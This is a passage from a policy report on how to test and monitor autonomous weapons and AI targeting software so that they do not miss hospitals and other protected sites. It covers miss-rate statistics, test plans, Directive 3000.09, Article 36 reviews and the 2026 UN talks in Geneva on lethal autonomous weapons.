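An override would also create a weakness, because anyone who wanted a hospital bombed would only have to make its mark look forged, which may be easier than hiding it. An army looking for an excuse to attack could set the detector to flag marks as forged on weak evidence, then blame the software afterward. The accusations in Gaza show how readily people who are not under fire can believe in fraud that nobody has proved.

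The humanitarian side has the better argument when a weapon has detected signs of fraud but not confirmed it. The weapon can keep watching and refer the case to a person, as with any other hold, and break off if nobody answers. The army then loses a strike but can still look for the vehicle later.

The Kabul bombing calls for a different response. Guards who face a possible bomb need barriers, inspections away from crowds and authority to defend themselves, whatever the vehicle looks like. A machine that fires on every ambulance approaching a checkpoint too fast would eventually kill a patient whose driver was hurrying.

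The one narrow exception is a claim that is physically impossible. If an object approaches a ship at three times the speed of sound while broadcasting a medical aircraft's code, the ship's automatic defenses can safely ignore the code, because no medical aircraft flies that fast. People can write and test such a rule before the weapon is in use, which they cannot do for a rule about which ambulances look suspicious.

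## Measuring missed detections before and during use

Hospitals vary too much for engineers to test a hospital detector fully, although they can fully test a rule that ignores a medical code from an object flying at three times the speed of sound. A military therefore has to estimate from a sample how often its system misses hospitals, and that estimate may stop being accurate once the system is used in war.

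### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose that testers show two programs the same 10,000 buildings, of which 200 are protected.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Protected sites missed | 10 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Lawful targets wrongly held | 190 of 9,800 | 10 of 9,800 |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 95% |

Two programs can both be 98 percent accurate even though one would leave nearly every protected site open to attack. Testers should report the false-alarm rate beside the miss rate, since a program that blocks every attack would have a miss rate of zero. Both rates depend on the threshold at which the program holds an attack, so testers have to use the same threshold that commanders will use.

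A single miss rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system misses 2 percent of protected sites by day and 40 percent at night, and 900 of its 1,000 test images were taken by day. In the test, it would miss 58 sites, or 5.8 percent. A force that carries out 80 percent of its attacks at night would face a miss rate of about 32 percent.

Testers should report separate miss rates for each class of protected person or site, and for each sensor, type of weather and region. A system that reliably detects hospitals may still miss medics on foot. Performance can also vary by region. One satellite classifier did much worse on images of Africa.

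### How many trials a claim needs

A system that passes a short test without a miss may have been lucky. If its true miss rate is m, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for m gives

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no misses in n trials, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. So 300 trials support a claim of less than 1 percent, and 3,000 support 0.1 percent. If the system does miss some sites, the same claim needs more trials:

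| Misses in the test | Highest plausible miss rate | Trials needed to support 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | about 630 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | about 1,050 |

The trials must be independent, and 300 frames from a video of one hospital count as little more than one trial. A common correction divides the number of images by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of images per site and r is how strongly results from the same site correlate, from 0 to 1. With ten images of each of 30 hospitals and an r of 0.5, the 300 images count as only about 55 independent trials. A perfect score then suggests a miss rate below about 5.5 percent, rather than below 1 percent.

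Repeating the test until the system passes also undermines the result. A system that misses 1 percent of sites has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. If it is tested ten times, with fresh sites each time, the chance that it passes at least once is about 40 percent. Testers should count every attempt and use new sites whenever developers have changed the software to fix earlier failures.

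Measuring missed detections separately for every condition requires many more trials. Six classes, two sensors, three types of weather and four regions give 144 combinations, or 43,200 trials at 300 per combination. A military could reduce the number by testing only the combinations it expects to use and prohibiting the rest. For example, if nobody has tested a drone's thermal camera on ambulances in snow, commanders would not be allowed to rely on it in those conditions.

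### From a miss rate to a number of strikes

A small miss rate can cause several wrongful strikes in a large campaign. Suppose a target list has 5,500 entries, 2 percent of them are protected, and the system misses 5 percent of those. The list then contains 110 protected sites, and the system misses five or six of them. The force will strike the missed sites unless somebody else notices the mistakes.

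The next table keeps the same assumed list and changes only the miss rate.

| Miss rate | Expected strikes on protected sites | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | more than 99% |
| 1% | 1.1 | about 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | about 10% |

Even a system that has passed 300 trials without a miss could therefore easily cause a wrongful strike in a campaign of this size. Reducing the share of protected sites on the list from 2 to 1 percent, for example by rechecking old records, would prevent as many wrongful strikes as halving the miss rate.

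### A test plan

People who did not build the system should choose the test sites and keep them secret from the developers. They also need an independent way to establish which sites are protected. If they had relied on the American targeting database, they would have marked a system correct for approving the school in Minab as a target. Health ministries, aid organizations and site visits are better sources.

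A reasonable test would include at least the following:

| Test | How to set it up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sites absent from the training data | Leave out whole towns or countries, not random images | Performance in a new war |
| Improvised clinics | Build mock clinics in tents, basements and shops | Misses where there is no typical appearance |
| Damaged or covered emblems | Cover a quarter, half and three quarters of each emblem with mud, snow or netting | The point at which detection fails |
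| Night images | Record the same sites by day and by night | The effect of darkness alone |
| Stale list entries | Plant errors in a copy of the no-strike list | Whether other checks catch an outdated record |
| The whole chain | Run cases from first intelligence to the order to fire, with the usual staff | Misses by people and software together |

Testing a system on images randomly held out from its training data is too easy because the training data may contain other pictures of the same hospital. A system can score well on this test and still perform badly in a town it wasn't trained on.

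The system may miss nearly all of the improvised clinics. That result would still be useful, because commanders would know not to rely on cameras to find them.

Testers will struggle to find 300 real examples of some cases, particularly surrender and battlefield wounds. They can use actors and simulated images to make up the number. But a system may miss more or fewer cases in simulated images than in real ones, so testers should run it on both kinds where available and trust the simulation only if the miss rates are similar.

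To simulate stale entries, testers could change a hospital's coordinates, delete a new clinic and give a school a military code. They would then count how many of these sites reach final approval as targets. This measures the defect that led to the Minab strike. A test of image recognition alone would not detect that defect.

Tests should cover the whole chain, including human review, because people can dismiss a correct warning. If the software misses 5 percent of protected sites and reviewers wrongly clear 10 percent of those it flags, the combined miss rate is 14.5 percent (5 + 0.10 × 95). The staff should work at the pace of a real operation, and some cases should include a misleading briefing or a failed radio link. Half of the teams should work without the software so that evaluators can tell whether it helped or just made the staff less careful.

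Such trials are slow but feasible. If each takes two hours, 300 trials need 600 hours, which ten teams could complete in about eight working days.

### Why misses are hard to count in use

Before a war, testers know which sites are protected, but after a strike, the attacker often never finds out what it hit. Drone video may show a building collapse without revealing who was inside. The attacker may have no troops nearby, and survivors may not know whom to tell. Damage assessments mainly establish whether the weapon destroyed its target, so they can record a precise strike on a misidentified clinic as a success.

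Two journalists, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, measured part of this gap for The New York Times Magazine in 2017. They visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, where an American-led coalition was fighting Islamic State. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their figure is a good measure of how little a military can learn from the air, but it is not a rate of missed detections, because it includes civilians who died near lawful targets.

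Logs are the easiest remedy. For every attack and every hold, a system can save the images, the software and list versions, the hold threshold, the result of each check and the name of the person who decided. Investigators could then tell whether the software missed a clinic or a reviewer dismissed its warning. Records of attacks that nobody has complained about are especially important, because undiscovered mistakes would be among those attacks.

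A command could also pick 300 strikes at random and investigate each one thoroughly, with new imagery and calls to local people. If none had hit a protected site, the rule of three would put the share of such strikes below 1 percent. To calculate the miss rate, the command would also need to know how many protected sites the system had correctly spared:

miss rate = sites wrongly struck / (sites wrongly struck + sites correctly held)

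With 10 in the first group and 90 in the second, the miss rate is 10 percent.

Another method comes from airport security, where software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to check whether staff notice them. A military could add invented targets to its review queue, each made from images of a known hospital or school under a false military label. Eight a day would provide 304 trials in 38 days, under real working conditions. The software would have to prevent these records from ever reaching a weapon, which could then strike the real hospital or school and kill many people.

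Outside groups such as Airwars collect names, photographs and witness accounts, and often learn of deaths that the attacker has missed. They usually cannot tell which software the attacker used or what it recommended. Combining their records with the military's can help to estimate how many incidents neither side knows about. Suppose the military has recorded 12 wrongful strikes and an outside group 20, and six appear in both sets of records:

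estimated total = (12 × 20) / 6 = 40

Together, the two sides know of 26 strikes, so about 14 remain unknown. The calculation assumes that a strike in one side's records is no more likely than other strikes to appear in the other side's. But both sides tend to hear about large attacks in cities, so the estimate is probably too low.

Unlike counts, published investigations explain how errors happened. People outside the military know about the missing database over Kunduz and the undelivered annex in Gaza only because of such investigations. But investigations mostly follow strikes that have already attracted attention. The reporters who exposed the mistake in Kabul had security camera footage, and few villages have such cameras or get visits from reporters from a major newspaper.

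### What the American staff cuts removed

The Pentagon had started to build an organization for this work. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm called for a common system for reporting incidents, teams to study the civilian surroundings of military operations, and measures to reduce confirmation bias in choosing targets. The plan also created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Congress wrote the center into law that December, though an office required by law can still go without staff.

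The cuts under Defense Secretary Hegseth reportedly halted the center's work on the no-strike list and left Central Command with one civilian harm specialist instead of ten. They also removed people who could compare outside reports with the military's own strike records. If each comparison takes three working days, ten people can complete about 800 a year and one person about 80. The remaining cases would go unexamined, and the official count of civilian deaths could fall even if targeting had not improved.

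Commanders can still appoint an officer to investigate a notorious strike, as they did after Minab. But an officer who investigates one strike and then returns to other duties is unlikely to notice that the same outdated code caused three smaller incidents.

In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The office checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions and would oversee much of the testing of autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon has lost capacity to find errors both before and after a system enters service.

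### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

A reviewer needs test results to judge whether an autonomous weapon is lawful. A weapon that fails to recognize 40 percent of ambulances at night might be lawful against warships but unlawful in a town. But Article 36 does not specify any tests or an acceptable miss rate, or require states to publish their reviews. Most states keep their reviews secret, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone measured missed detections.

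States have some reason to keep test results secret, because an opponent who knew that a system overlooked camouflaged vehicles or spared anyone lying down could exploit that. A state could withhold these details and still publish the number of trials, the classes of protected sites it tested and an overall miss rate for each class.

It is also unclear how much software the duty covers. A missile is obviously a weapon, but a database or an image classifier may only supply information to one. Experts at UN talks in Geneva agreed in September 2026 to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together". The law professor Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this wording could extend Article 36 reviews to parts of a network that might feed into an attack. Earlier drafts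 had required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery does not need. Sari doubts that the change was clearly intended. The broader reading would be better for protected sites, since the fault at Minab was in a database, not the missile.

A retrained classifier may miss protected sites that the old version recognized. Engineers can update a classifier overnight, as they did with the algorithms used in Ukraine. Automatically running a fixed set of test cases after each update would catch some of the new misses without a full legal review.

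### American directives

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must break off or request further instructions.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected environment requires new approval. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt if they engage only objects.

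The directive also covers the period after a weapon enters service. The testing office must set standards for collecting data, and officials must monitor whether changed conditions require more tests. For example, a drone moved from desert to snow would need them.

These are good requirements, but the directive leaves the numbers to officials, with the under secretary for research and engineering overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It mainly addresses unintended engagements in general, so a program could report a low overall rate without a separate figure for hospitals. The directive leaves out programs that only propose targets. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so this policy does not require an AI agent sent to disable a supply network to pass these tests.

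The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of the previous administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the existing definitions over replacing them. For protected sites, the most valuable update would extend the testing requirements to software that proposes targets.

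### The UN talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons.

Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), a provisional draft, states should conduct legal reviews, test weapons with realistic simulations, and review them again after significant changes. They should also try to prevent biased training data and automation bias. The draft used stronger language for incidents, where states "must" have effective ways to investigate and report possible violations. A state that followed the draft would have had to collect most of the data needed to calculate miss rates, though the draft did not mention them.

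The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, after major changes on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. According to 凤凰网, the two countries also removed wording that would have required systems to work predictably and reliably. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

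The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, supports part of this account. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the report had lost important paragraphs. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stressed what remained, including measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's expected effects. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report weaker than the discussions behind it but sufficient to begin negotiating a treaty.

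Russia's delegate told the same meeting that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that these weapons can reduce harm. The last claim may be true for some weapons, but it depends on error rates. A state could support it by publishing how often its weapon and its soldiers each misidentify protected people under the same conditions.

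States then met in Geneva from November 16 for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which could have opened treaty negotiations. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from a treaty supporter's viewpoint. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had won majority support early in the week. In the closing hours, Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" or the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 on Saturday morning, November 21, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

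The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Any testing requirement in the new instrument will need the agreement of every participating state, including the two that reportedly removed "reliable" from the September report. Løvold expects states that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention, an approach Russia called counterproductive in September.
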